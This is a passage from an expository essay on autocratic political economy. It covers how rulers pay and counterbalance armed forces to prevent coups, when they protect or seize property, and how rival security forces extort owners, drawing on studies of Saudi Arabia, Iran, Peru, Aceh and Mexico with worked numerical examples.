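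A ruler can make his promises more believable by making it easier for his supporters to punish him for breaking them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader can recruit more support if his followers form a court where they learn how he treats each of them. If he cheats one, he loses the trust of all and may fall, so he has a reason to keep his word. But counterbalancing keeps commanders apart, which also makes it harder for them to punish a ruler who does not pay. He may then have to pay them more now, because they discount his promises of later payment.

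Foreign partners might serve as guarantors instead. *Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (2026) argues that bilateral defense agreements give the military resources that the government cannot easily divert and that a coup would put at risk. Across 160 countries from 1980 to 2010, governments with at least one such agreement had significantly lower odds of a coup attempt. Part of this difference may arise because foreign states have good reason not to sign with a president who is about to fall.

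### Forms of payment

**Saudi Arabia** pays tribes as well as individual soldiers. Its National Guard has long included part-time tribal levies alongside the regular brigades, and the monarchy has used the levies' stipends to subsidize tribal families and their sheikhs. This gives the sheikhs a reason to keep their men loyal. The Guard also runs hospitals and housing for its members, who lose access to both if they lose their jobs.

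The prince who hands out such benefits can win the tribes' loyalty for himself, and the ruler who funds them may end up financing a rival. Abdullah, who later became king, commanded the Guard from the early 1960s until 2010, when his son Miteb took over. In November 2017 King Salman, Abdullah's half-brother, dismissed Miteb, and the authorities detained him in an anti-corruption purge. Many observers thought the purpose was to bring the last independent force under the control of Salman's son, Mohammed bin Salman.

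**Syria** had less cash, so it used import licenses and smuggling. Suppose a refrigerator costs $300 abroad and sells for $500 in Damascus because the government restricts imports. A license to import a thousand of them is worth up to $200,000, and it costs the treasury nothing because customers pay the higher price. The regime can reward a security chief with a license and cancel it if he disappoints. Allowing smuggling is even simpler, since the government only has to leave the border unguarded. But smuggling is harder to control, because an officer's profit depends on where he serves and whom he knows, and he may keep earning it after he stops being loyal. The 4th Armored Division under Maher al-Asad later profited from the trade in captagon, an illegal amphetamine, and still put up no serious resistance in December 2024.

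**Iran** gives its Revolutionary Guards contracts and companies. After the war with Iraq, the government encouraged them to earn money by rebuilding the country. Their main contractor, the Khatam al-Anbiya Construction Headquarters, has built dams, roads, pipelines and gas facilities, often under contracts awarded without competitive bidding. In 2009 a consortium linked to the Guards bought just over half of the state telephone company for nearly $8 billion, after the authorities had disqualified the main rival bidder on security grounds.

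Oil has since become more important. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Guards controlled up to half of Iran's oil exports, compared with about a fifth three years earlier. Sanctions helped them, because selling oil in secret requires front companies and tankers that can hide their movements. Estimates of their share of the economy range from about a tenth to more than half, depending on which pension funds, foundations and subcontractors they include. All these figures predate the war of 2026.

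Commanders who own a company could lose a steady income under a new regime, so ownership can make them more loyal to the current one than a bonus would. However, the company also gives them money that the ruler does not control, as gold did for Hemedti in Sudan. The profits go mainly to commanders and their associates, so an ordinary guardsman who receives little of the money may have no more reason to fight than a badly paid soldier in the regular army.

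A ruler can also hand over an existing state company. In Binetti's example, Nicolás Maduro put a National Guard general in charge of Venezuela's state oil company in November 2017, after protests.

### Does military spending prevent coups?

If governments can buy soldiers' loyalty, countries that spend more on soldiers should have fewer coups, but the evidence is mixed. Sabaté and colleagues report that Gabriel Leon, using data on 153 countries from 1963 to 1999, found coups less likely where military spending was high. Powell found that higher spending was linked to fewer coup attempts only when he measured it per soldier or per head rather than in total, and two other cross-country studies found no significant relationship.

 

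A government that fears a coup may change its military budget, and the budget may in turn affect the risk of a coup, so Collier and Hoeffler (2006), in *Grand Extortion*, estimated both effects together. In their theory, any officer might try to seize power, so a government that faces a small risk trims the army when the risk rises. Where the risk is already high, the army operates as a protection racket, in which the officers collectively threaten a coup unless they get a bigger budget. Because the threat could get them purged, they make it only where the government is frightened enough to pay.

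Their worldwide data fit this pattern. Governments with a yearly coup risk below about 9 percent spent less on the military as the risk rose, and those above that level spent more. The average risk was only about 1.6 percent, so most governments were below the threshold. Military spending had no significant effect on the risk of a coup in the worldwide sample, and *Coup Traps* (2005), by the same two economists, had found that high spending might even increase it.

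In Africa, by contrast, Collier and Hoeffler found that governments raised military spending when the risk of a coup grew. They used a list of 145 plots, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups. The extra money significantly reduced successful coups but had a weaker effect on plots and failed attempts. They conclude that it bought off the most dangerous officers but did not address lesser discontent.

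They also consider another explanation, that frightened governments spend more because they are setting up presidential guards and paramilitary police. They reject it because governments worldwide cut spending when the risk rises. This is unconvincing because, under their own theory, governments behave differently at high risk. Some of what looks like extortion could be the cost of counterbalancing.

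Total budgets also don't show who gets the money. Sabaté and colleagues collected figures on officers' pay in Spain, including supplements, at five-year intervals from 1850 to 1915. Spain averaged more than one coup every four years between 1833 and 1874. Under the monarchy restored in 1874, successful coups stopped for almost half a century. Total military spending stagnated, but officers' pay rose steadily, and higher pay was associated with fewer coups. The restored monarchy also brought a new political settlement, so pay may only partly explain the decline in coups. Still, the Spanish case offers a plausible reason why studies of total spending disagree, since the totals include equipment, such as warships, that does little to satisfy discontented officers.

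Whom a government should pay depends on who is likely to plot a coup. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) distinguished coups by senior officers from coups by lower-ranking combat officers in the Middle East and North Africa. Counterbalancing and larger defense budgets worked better against senior officers. Lower-ranking officers were less likely to attempt coups where governments spent more on social programs, perhaps because little of the defense budget reaches them.

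The evidence that soldiers profit from taking power is clearer. In *Coups d'état and defense spending*, Bove and Nisticò (2014) compared 40 countries that had coups with estimates, built from data on similar countries, of what would have happened without them. Successful coups led to a large increase in military spending as a share of the economy. *V* in the formula therefore includes a bigger budget, and a ruler who wants to prevent a coup has to offer some of that increase in advance.

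### Oil, aid and the price of loyalty

Oil money is convenient for paying soldiers because it arrives in foreign currency and taxpayers have little say over it. According to Binetti, more than half the money in an offshore fund for Cameroon's oil income disappeared between 1977 and 2006. In the Republic of the Congo, Denis Sassou-Nguesso used oil revenue to fund presidential guards and loyal paramilitaries.

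Oil also raises what a ruler must pay soldiers to stay loyal, because soldiers who seize the state get the oil too. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, with a 50 percent chance of success, δ at 0.9 and soldiers at 2 percent of the population, the elite has to give soldiers about 46 cents of every extra dollar of resource income. The elite keeps the rest, so oil can still leave a ruler better off.

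Binetti tested whether resource income pays for rival forces, using data on 107 countries from 1970 to 2013. On the index he used, two equally large forces score 2, and an army with a guard a quarter of its size scores about 1.5. A one-standard-deviation increase in resource income was associated with a rise of 0.67 in the index, and a similar increase in coup risk with a rise of 0.8.

Coup risk affected the index about five times as strongly in the countries with the least resource income as in those with the most, where the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Binetti argues that creating a new force at a dangerous moment can provoke the army, so a ruler who can afford it buys off his opponents instead, while a poorer one has to take the risk. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weak evidence, and Binetti did not measure whether rulers bought off their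 opponents.

His main example is Nigeria. General Yakubu Gowon took power in 1966 after two coups in one year, and he broke up the army and redeployed soldiers by ethnicity and region. By 1975 he had a great deal of oil money and had gone back on a promise to hand over power. This time he left the army's structure alone, doubled civil servants' pay on average and spent heavily on the cities. Binetti does not mention that officers overthrew Gowon that July while he was at a summit in Uganda. The colonel who announced the coup on the radio commanded the brigade that guarded Gowon. Evidently Gowon had spent too little, or nothing, on the people who could remove him.

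Foreign aid can work in much the same way. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that raising aid from 5.4 percent of national income, the average in their sample, to the African level of 9.9 percent increases the risk of a coup by 37 percent. They also estimate that aid indirectly finances around 40 percent of African military spending, because a government that receives money for schools can move its own money to the army. Donors may therefore be indirectly funding a presidential guard that they would never agree to pay for. A ruler without oil or aid has to raise the money through taxes or by taking property.

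## When a ruler protects owners and when he takes from them

Taxes bring in money every year, while seizing property brings it in at once. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler's choice between them depends on how long he expects to stay in power.

### Taxing or seizing

The warlords who ruled much of China in the 1920s taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people in the territory of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explains this by the warlord's interest in future taxes. A roving bandit takes whatever he can because he will soon be gone. A "stationary bandit" stays and takes only part of what people earn, because they will work and invest if they can keep the rest, which gives him a larger income to tax. He also has reason to stop others from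 robbing them, although this is difficult if his own forces are doing the robbing.

Olson expects such a ruler to tax owners heavily, raising taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he collected less. But owners can keep what is left and add to it.

A ruler who cares only about the next twelve months gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. He also gains by defaulting on his debts and printing money.

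Most rulers are somewhere in between. Let *R* be a ruler's yearly revenue if owners feel safe, *K* the value of what he could seize, and *S* his yearly revenue after a seizure, when owners invest less and hide more. Let *d* be the value he puts today on a dollar next year, which rises with his chance of still being in power to spend it. Protecting owners brings him *R* every year. Seizing brings him *K* now and *S* in every later year. He protects them if

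*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *K* + *dS*/(1 − *d*),

which is the same as

*d* ≥ (*K* − *R*)/(*K* − *S*).

Suppose *R* is 10, *K* is 60 and *S* is 4. These numbers are invented, as are those in later examples that cite no source.

| Value of next year's dollar (*d*) | Protecting is worth | Seizing is worth | The ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | seizes |
| 0.8 | 50 | 76 | seizes |
| 0.95 | 200 | 136 | protects |

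The choice changes at a *d* of about 0.89.

The threshold also depends on the asset. A state that seizes an oil field can keep pumping, so *S* might be 9 instead of 4, which raises the threshold to 0.98. A consulting firm is worth little once its staff have left. If *K* is only 15 and *S* is 1, the threshold falls to 0.36. The same ruler may therefore nationalize oil fields but leave consulting firms in private hands.

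Owners' expectations also matter, because *R* is high only if they believe they are safe. As Olson points out, no court can hold an autocrat to his promise, so owners never fully believe it. If that doubt keeps *R* down to 7, the threshold rises to about 0.95. A ruler with a *d* of 0.92 would have protected owners if they had trusted him, but because they doubt him, he seizes their property.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao were not trying to maximize profits. This is a serious problem for the theory, because a short time horizon cannot explain why Stalin, who was firmly in power, forced Soviet peasants into collective farms. The formula fits him only if he thought he could get more out of collective farms than private ones, or if he valued control over the peasants for its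 own sake.

### How a counterweight changes the choice

If dividing his forces makes a ruler less likely to fall, it raises *d* and gives him more reason to leave owners alone. The size of this effect depends on how much danger he was in before.

In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson (1996) calculated how often autocrats faced coup attempts between 1948 and 1982. The chance of an attempt was 32 percent in an autocrat's first year, 20 percent in his second, and below 10 percent in most years after the sixth. According to the early estimates of how well counterweights work, about 40 percent of attempts succeed on average, and counterweights halve that rate. The table combines these figures for a ruler whom only a coup could remove and who would value next year's dollar at 0.95 if he were certain to keep power. With the earlier values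 of *R*, *K* and *S*, he protects owners if *d* is at least 0.893.

| Yearly chance of a coup attempt | *d* without counterweights | *d* with counterweights |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.828: seizes | 0.889: seizes |
| 20% | 0.874: seizes | 0.912: protects |
| 10% | 0.912: protects | 0.931: protects |

The counterweight prevents seizure only in the middle row. In the most dangerous position, the ruler seizes owners' property even with a counterweight, though the choice is close. In the safest, he would protect it without one. The calculation holds the danger constant, so a new ruler who expects to become safer has more reason to wait than the table suggests.

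A new guard may also provoke more coup attempts, as De Bruin's findings suggest, and this can cancel its benefit. If the chance of an attempt doubled from 10 to 20 percent while the chance of success halved, *d* would stay at 0.912. Owners would be no safer, despite the added expense of the guard.

### Do owners do better under rulers who last?

Clague and colleagues tested Olson's argument by comparing autocrats' time in office with six measures of property and contract rights. One of these, which they call contract-intensive money, is the share of a country's money that people do not hold as cash. People hold more cash when they fear that a bank or the government will take their deposits. The other five were two sets of risk ratings for foreign investors, a credit rating for government debt, inflation, and the gap between official and black-market exchange rates.

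Within countries, all six measures except the credit rating improved significantly the longer an autocrat had ruled. An elected leader's time in office made much less difference, presumably because courts and legislatures protect property whoever is in charge. The results were similar for the length of time a family or party had ruled. This matters for monarchies, where a king who means to leave the country to his son plans beyond his own lifetime.

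The improvements were modest. As an autocrat's tenure rose from two years to ten, the share of contract-intensive money rose by about 2 percentage points, and one of the investor ratings rose by 0.8 points on a 50-point scale. The ratings also cover corruption and the quality of the bureaucracy, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean that rulers seized less property.

Respecting property could also lengthen a ruler's tenure by helping the economy, but Clague and colleagues offer two reasons to doubt that this explains the link. First, an autocrat's future tenure did not explain current property rights any better than his past tenure did. Second, elected leaders depend more than autocrats on pleasing the public, so if good policy were producing long tenure, the link should have been stronger for them, but it was weaker. An attempt to isolate the effect of tenure with instrumental variables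 gave mixed results.

They also point out a bias in the opposite direction. An insecure autocrat may seize property to pay his forces and allies, and stay in power because of it. Years later he counts as a long-serving ruler with a poor record on property, which makes long tenure look less beneficial to owners than it is.

A ruler may have reasons other than long tenure to protect property. *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership*, a 2015 reply to Olson, proposes that rulers who own assets and expect to leave office will want secure property rights to protect their assets afterward. This can work only where people who lose power can keep their wealth.

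In Azerbaijan, the foreign company Fondel lost its investment in an aluminum business, probably because it had lost its protector. Ilham Aliyev had succeeded his ailing father, Heydar, as president in 2003. In October 2005, the government jailed the economy minister, Farhad Aliyev, who was not related to the president, and Farhad's brother Rafiq, who also had a stake in the aluminum business. According to *Personalist Property* (2023), a study of when autocracies seize foreign investments, Fondel alleged that the state began interfering with the business that same month.

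### Seizing property to prove loyalty

Olson's argument implies that new rulers threaten owners because those rulers may soon lose power. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, also think that new dictators are dangerous to owners, but argue that these dictators seize property to stay in power.

A new dictator owes his position to a group of backers, often army officers, who have little reason to trust him, since he may have just betrayed the previous ruler. The country's old elite can offer him money to leave it alone, and with its support he could stop depending on his backers. If he takes the elite's wealth instead, he gives up that option, and his backers can see that he still needs them.

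The appendix *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation* treats this as a game in which the backers do not know whether the dictator is loyal. Suppose the elite owns 100. A dictator who seizes it keeps 60 and gives his backers 40. If he does not seize it, he can still extract 60 from the elite. A loyal dictator splits that 60 equally with his backers, while a disloyal one keeps it all. The backers can attempt a coup, which costs them 45 and has a 50 percent chance of success.

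Suppose also that the backers see a dictator who doesn't seize property as disloyal and respond with a coup. Seizing it lowers a loyal dictator's payoff by 20 and a disloyal one's by 40, because the disloyal one wanted the elite as an ally.

| Dictator | Leaves the elite alone and faces a coup | Seizes its wealth and keeps his backers |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 15 | 40 |
| Disloyal | 30 | 20 |

Only the loyal dictator seizes the elite's property, so the backers are right to judge a dictator's loyalty by whether he seizes. If he spares the elite, the backers prefer a coup, which is worth 5 to them, to accepting him, which is worth nothing. If he seizes, they prefer to keep him, because a coup is worth 25 to them and they already have 40.

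The signal stops working if a coup is too likely to succeed. If the chance of success were 70 percent, a disloyal dictator who spared the elite could expect only 18. Seizing its wealth would bring him 20, because the backers would still prefer their 40 to a coup worth 37. He would therefore seize it, just as a loyal dictator would, so the elite would lose everything and the backers could not tell whether he was loyal.

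Albertus and Menaldo tested the argument on Latin American dictators. According to *Personalist Property*, they found that new autocrats were more likely to seize private land and that doing so lengthened their time in power. Part of this link may reflect the existing strength of the dictators who seized land, since attacking the country's richest families is risky without solid military support.

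Peru is the clearest example. Albertus's *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution Under Autocracy* examines the land reform that followed General Juan Velasco's coup of October 1968. The largest 1 percent of landowners held 80 percent of private land and had long interfered in the army's affairs. Pedro Beltrán, head of the landowners' association, had even ordered a military college to stop teaching nonmilitary subjects. Velasco's inner circle was made up of provincial colonels, mostly from poor families, who owed the landowners nothing.

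Between 1969 and 1980 Velasco and his successor, General Francisco Morales Bermúdez, seized about 15,000 properties, or 45 percent of all agricultural land. Owners received roughly a tenth of the land's market value, mostly in bonds that inflation later made nearly worthless. The two generals doubled the size of the military and more than quintupled its funding. Velasco ruled for seven years and Morales Bermúdez for five, while most Latin American autocrats between 1935 and 2008 lasted less than two years.

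Albertus compared land seizures across Peru's 23 departments. The government seized more properties where land was more concentrated and where there were more large estates. It did not concentrate on areas where guerrillas had fought or where the poorest farmers lived, as it might have if it had mainly feared a revolution or wanted to help the poor. Most of the land went to cooperatives of the people who already worked it, the peasants best able to organize against the government. In the formula's terms, the generals gained little of *K* for themselves, but they raised *d*.

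The timing of the land reform fits this explanation less well. If rulers seize property to prove their loyalty, most seizures should come early in their time in office, but Velasco did not speed up the reform until 1972. The peak in 1976 fits better, because it came the year after Morales Bermúdez took over. Many officers also supported land reform on principle, as Albertus acknowledges, so they might have carried it out even if Velasco had not needed to prove his loyalty.

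By this argument, some new dictators have reason to leave the rich alone. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and the Somoza family in Nicaragua drew their support from the existing elite, so seizing its property would have destroyed their own base. *On the Political Economy of Autocratic Land Reform* describes a ruler who gives confiscated land to his own elite, to strengthen their support, and to the people who farm it, to weaken their opposition. In that model, the more unequal landholding is at the start, the more likely the reform is to make it more unequal. An owner's safety under a new dictator therefore depends heavily on whether the dictator's backers are the owner's friends or rivals.

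### Seizing property to pay the forces

A ruler with several armed forces must pay each of them to stay loyal. If he can pay out of ordinary revenue, these payments do not by themselves make him more likely to seize property, because he owes the same amount whether he protects owners or not. Seizure becomes more likely when he has to pay before he has collected enough in taxes.

The ruler with a *d* of 0.95 would normally protect owners, but this year his forces need a single payment of 25, and he has only 10. If he does not pay, he will probably fall, and the value he puts on next year's dollar drops to 0.4 until the crisis has passed.

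| Choice | Calculation | Value to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Protect owners and leave the forces unpaid | 10 + 0.4 × 200 | 90 |
| Seize property and pay the forces | 60 − 25 + 0.95 × 80 | 111 |
| Borrow 15, protect owners and pay the forces | 10 − 25 + 0.95 × 200 | 175 |

In the calculations, later revenue is worth 200 to the ruler if owners stay safe and 80 after a seizure. The last row assumes that he can borrow at a rate that matches his own *d*. Borrowing would be best for both him and the owners, but lenders know that he may default, and the rulers most likely to need a loan are the least likely to get one. Oil income or foreign aid can provide the money instead. A ruler with none of these sources seizes property even though he cares about future revenue, because he may otherwise lose power.

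Laurent-Désiré Kabila, who led the rebels that took power in Congo in 1997, was in this position. According to *Personalist Property*, he turned on the Rwandan and Ugandan governments that had helped him win, which led to a new war. He also had his ally Anselme Masasu executed, and troops Masasu had recruited left the front. After that, few supporters could rely on Kabila's promises of future rewards, so he had to pay them in advance. He seized the country's only rail operator and demanded large payments from investors, then demanded more after they had signed contracts.

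In 2000 Kabila sold an Israeli company a three-year monopoly on diamond exports and forced every other trader out of the market. One of his advisers later explained that the war was still going on and "the soldiers had to be paid". The monopoly brought in only $20 million, because investors knew by then how he treated them. He still paid his bodyguards poorly and irregularly, and they killed him a few months later.

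*Personalist Property* also compares autocracies, using records of major seizures of foreign investments from 1950 to 2010 and a score for personalism, meaning how far a ruler is free of control by his own elite. On average, more personalist rulers were neither more nor less likely to seize foreign firms. The study also looked at 86 cases in which a leader died or left office because of illness or an accident, since the timing of these departures had little to do with the economy. The risk of a seizure rose by roughly 11 to 16 percentage points in the years of transition, but only if the departing ruler had been personalist.

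This fits Olson's concern about succession. A ruler who secures himself by weakening everyone around him may be safe for owners while he lives, but his successor inherits few institutions and many people to pay. Kabila's case suggests that the successor may pay them with property taken from others.

Institutions can restrain a ruler from taking property if they have their own power. Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, found that legislatures made property safer in autocracies where the leader shared power with a party or other organized elite, but not under personal rule. A personalist ruler can ignore his legislature or fill it with people who depend on him. Counterbalancing might further weaken restraints on the ruler, because commanders who cannot coordinate a coup also cannot jointly stop him from breaking his promises to owners.

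Nobody appears to have measured the effect of counterbalancing itself on expropriation. The personalism score comes closest, since one of its eight components records whether a ruler has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself. But the other seven cover matters such as party appointments and purges of officers, so the score does not isolate the effect of the guard. The records of seizures also cover only foreign firms, while Velasco's main targets were Peruvian landowners. A direct test is possible, at least for foreign firms, because De Bruin's data on security forces and the records of seizures overlap from 1960 to 2010.

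## What several armed forces take from owners, and whom they protect

Even if the ruler leaves an owner alone, the owner may still have to pay the ruler's soldiers. If an army, a guard and a police force can each stop his trucks or close his factory, each can charge him for not doing so. His total payment depends heavily on whether the forces set their charges together or separately.

### Three tolls on one road

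Weak governments that do not control their agencies have very high levels of corruption, according to Shleifer and Vishny's *Corruption* (1993). This is partly because officials set their bribes separately. When a business needs the consent of several officials, together they charge more than a single official would, and less business gets done.

Suppose the number of trucks that use a road each day is 100 minus the total charge per truck. A single force that controls the road earns the most by charging 50. Fifty trucks still use the road, and the force collects 2,500 a day.

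Three forces with a checkpoint each could split that charge and collect about 833 apiece, but each would gain by charging more. If the guard alone raises its charge from 16.7 to 33.3, traffic falls from 50 trucks to about 33. The guard's revenue rises to 1,111, while the army's and the police's fall to 556 each. The guard gains 278 and the other two together lose twice that, but the guard has no reason to care about their losses. The army and the police have the same incentive, so the arrangement breaks down. If the others charge a combined *C*, a force does best by charging (100 − *C*)/2, and with three forces the charges settle at 25 each.

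| Separate forces | Charge by each | Total charge | Trucks | Combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 |

Three forces therefore leave only a quarter of the traffic, and they also collect a quarter less than one force would.

The forces would collect more if their commanders agreed on a common charge and kept to it. The ruler would benefit too, if he relies on bribes to cover part of his loyalty payments. But commanders who meet to fix tolls can also plan a coup, which the ruler divided his forces to prevent. In this example, keeping the commanders apart costs the forces 625 a day, and the ruler may have to make up the difference from the treasury.

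Shleifer and Vishny also argue that bribes do more damage than taxes because officials have to keep them secret. An officer who has to hide his income has reason to deal with a few firms he trusts and keep newcomers out.

Rivalry between forces has the opposite effect when they sell the same protection and an owner needs to buy it only once. Suppose the three forces guard three different roads to the same port, at a cost of 5 per truck. Each can attract the others' customers by charging slightly less, so the charge falls toward 5 and about 95 trucks travel. This requires that the forces do not agree to keep the price up, and that whichever force an owner pays can prevent the other two from stopping his trucks.

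That last condition is hard to meet under rulers who counterbalance, because they want forces that can block one another. A force that could reliably keep the others off a customer's property might also be able to keep them from defending the palace. Owners in such a state are probably more likely to have to pay several forces than to have several competing to protect them.

### Soldiers and truckers in Aceh

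In *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) observed bribery directly, which researchers can rarely do. They sent local surveyors along with truck drivers in Aceh, a province at the northern tip of Sumatra, Indonesia. The surveyors did not stand out because drivers usually traveled with an assistant. On 304 trips between November 2005 and July 2006, they recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to soldiers, police and weigh-station staff.

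The payments averaged about $40 a trip, or 13 percent of the cost of the journey, which was more than the wages of the driver and his assistant. At a typical checkpoint the driver handed over between 55 cents and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 checkpoint payments. Drivers who refused to pay risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket that would mean days in court.

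Indonesia had sent these forces to Aceh to fight separatists, so they were not counterweights. But the army, the militarized police and the regular police all collected payments from the same trucks. After a peace agreement in August 2005, the government withdrew 31,690 of its 55,480 soldiers and police from the province in four waves. On the road from the Acehnese town of Meulaboh to the city of Medan, the average number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 31 to between two and three. On the part of the road in the province of North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody, the number stayed at about 12. Olken and Barron could see how officers in North Sumatra responded when their rivals in Aceh left.

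For every 10 percent fall in the expected number of checkpoints along the route, the officers in North Sumatra raised the average bribe at their checkpoints by roughly 5 to 8 percent, which took away part of what drivers gained from the withdrawal. Olken and Barron estimate that an 80 percent cut in checkpoints, from 90 to 18, reduced payments at checkpoints by only 51 percent.

These results show that officers took account of other officers' charges, but it is less clear whether each officer set his own. If a single authority had fixed the total for the whole road, the remaining checkpoints would have raised their charges enough to recover all the lost revenue. Officers who set charges separately would have recovered only part of it. Most of the estimates fit either possibility. In a 2007 draft, Olken and Barron concluded that the officers set charges separately, but the published article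 is more cautious about this test.

A second test compares districts within Aceh that lost their troops at different times. When the number of checkpoints in a district fell by 10 percent, the total drivers paid to cross it fell by about 6 or 7 percent. A district commander who controlled the total would have kept it constant as checkpoints closed, so the result suggests that even officers in the same district set their charges separately. A version of the test based on troop numbers is too imprecise to confirm this. If the main estimate is right, merging three forces into one would help drivers only if the new commander could control what his men charged.

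The simple road model also predicts much more damage than Aceh suffered. With 18 independent takers, it leaves about 5 trucks out of 100, yet in Aceh trade continued and each bribe was small. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may have held back for fear of a political backlash that would close all the checkpoints. Events after they announced early results at a press conference in April 2006 give this some support. The local newspaper led with the story for four days, and about two weeks later the number of checkpoints in Aceh began to fall, dropping by more than a quarter.

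Officers charged more for newer trucks and trucks with valuable cargo. A visible gun raised the payment by about 17 percent, and each additional officer raised it by about 5 percent. On the Meulaboh road, bribes also rose by about 16 percent between the start and the end of a trip, while the other road in the study showed no clear pattern. A driver close to his destination has fewer bribes still to pay, so the last officers can ask for more. An investor whose finished factory needs only one more permit is in much the same position as that driver.

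When an armed force knows more about owners, it can reduce the loss of trade and still leave owners worse off. If a single force on the imaginary road knew exactly what each trip was worth to the driver, it could charge each driver that amount. All 100 trucks would run, the force would collect 5,000, and the drivers would keep nothing. A security service with files on every merchant is closer to having this knowledge than a soldier at a roadblock is.

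The army, the militarized police and the military police in Aceh also sold places in protected convoys, for between $32 and $64. A convoy fee evidently did not exempt drivers from the other tolls, though competition among the three forces might have helped drivers. Until March 2006 every truck on the Meulaboh road traveled in a convoy, although the rebels were no longer active, and the average trip there still cost more than $20 at checkpoints.

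### Why an officer might take the whole firm

Research on corruption usually treats low-level officials as a threat to a firm's income. Markus argues that in Russia and Ukraine these officials also threaten the owner's hold on the firm, and that they are a more pervasive danger than the ruler. His evidence covers 2000 to 2012 and includes a survey of firms and more than 150 interviews with business owners, policy makers and bureaucrats.

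An official may seize a firm that already pays him because a rival might otherwise seize it first. Olson's stationary bandit leaves people enough to keep producing, and a police chief could do the same on a smaller scale, but he has rivals. Suppose he can collect 10 a year from a firm or seize it and make 60, and he values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. If nobody else can seize the firm, the yearly payments are worth 200 to him, so he leaves it with its owner. If two other services each have a 10 percent chance of seizing it in any year, the payments are worth only about 43, so he does better to seize it first. The other services can reason the same way, which makes all of them quicker to seize.

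Rulers make extortion worse when they move officers around to stop them from building a following. An officer who expects to lose his post next month won't collect next year's bribes, so he has little reason to leave owners able to pay them.

Markus quotes the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who thinks Putin underpays law enforcers on purpose so that they live on bribes. This saves the state money and lets Putin have disloyal officers jailed for corruption. In the loyalty formula, the bribes supply the rent and the threat of prison raises *L*, what an officer loses if he turns against the ruler. Markus instead thinks the ruler lacks control over them, but both views could be partly right. A president can have a particular general arrested, but he cannot supervise every policeman and tax inspector in the provinces, and he may benefit from leaving them unsupervised.

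A ruler's promise does not bind officials he cannot control, so Markus recommends that firms ally with their workers, nearby communities and foreign partners, who would also lose if an official took the business. This protection, unlike a friendly general's, does not depend on one man keeping his job.

### Protection for a few in Mexico

A firm can also give someone powerful a share of its profits. In *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer study this arrangement in Mexico between 1876 and 1929, a period that included the long rule of Porfirio Díaz, a revolution and a decade of civil war. They ask why so much instability did not stop the economy from growing, and argue that an investor needs the government to respect his own property, but not necessarily everyone else's.

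Wasserman (2005) explains how the system worked in *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business*, a review of the book. Díaz's administration could not collect much tax, and Mexico's past defaults made it hard to borrow abroad. He gave selected businessmen monopolies or near-monopolies and used some of the resulting rents to win over or defeat his opponents. An 1897 law let each state governor grant one bank charter, which went to the governor's political allies. This gave the governors a stake in the banks and a reason to turn on Díaz if he took the banks' property.

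An armed partner can protect an owner by making theft too risky for the government. Suppose a government could take 60 from a bank, but a regional strongman who shares the bank's profits would rebel if he lost them. If the rebellion had a 30 percent chance of success and the government valued staying in power at 250, it would expect to lose 75 on average by robbing the bank. That is more than the 60 it would gain, so it would rob the bank only if the bank had no such partner.

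Counterbalancing weakens this protection. If a loyal guard cut the rebellion's chance of success to 10 percent, the government would expect to lose only 25 by robbing the bank, so it would go ahead. A commander in a divided state may therefore be able to protect an owner from other commanders but not from the ruler.

After the revolution, farming was the clearest case of armed men acting as property owners' partners. The fighting had removed the local bosses who used to protect large landowners, so the landowners turned to revolutionary generals, who enforced their property rights in exchange for rents. Manufacturers relied on organized labor instead. The government gave manufacturers tariff protection, and unions got higher wages and job security in return for supporting the government in fraudulent elections and against armed rebels.

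The evidence that the system worked is strongest for manufacturing. In the book's chapter *Industry*, Haber, Razo and Maurer report that political turmoil had little effect on the sector's size, ownership structure or productivity growth, except between 1914 and 1917. Banks fared much worse. The faction that eventually won the civil war shut down two-thirds of them and stole the gold and silver reserves of several important ones. Lending grew rapidly again in the 1920s, once the new government had restored the old arrangement between bankers and politicians, although peace would also have helped. Selective protection seems to have survived changes of government reasonably well, but it gave owners little safety while rival armies fought over the country, as owners in Khartoum also found.

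The system harmed owners without connections even in peacetime. Banks lent mainly to their own directors' businesses, and firms without collateral could not borrow. After the revolution, President Plutarco Elías Calles and his brother-in-law received large loans from the new national bank, while the government in effect defaulted on its foreign creditors.

Markus mentions a similar argument about China. When the children of senior party officials run companies, they are in effect hostages, because a government that seized those companies would hurt its own leaders' families.

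### Choosing a patron

In a capital with several security services, an owner has to decide which one to pay. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year. Without a patron, the owner loses 25 to each of three services and keeps 25. With a patron in one service who takes 40 and keeps the other two away, the owner keeps 60. But if the patron loses power, his rivals take the firm. The table shows what the firm is worth to an owner who values a dollar next year at 95 cents today.

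| Owner's position | Yearly chance of losing the firm | Value of the firm to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| No patron, and the services only take bribes | 0% | 500 |
| No patron, and the services sometimes seize firms | 10% | 172 |
| Patron with a secure position | 5% | 615 |
| Patron with an insecure position | 10% | 414 |

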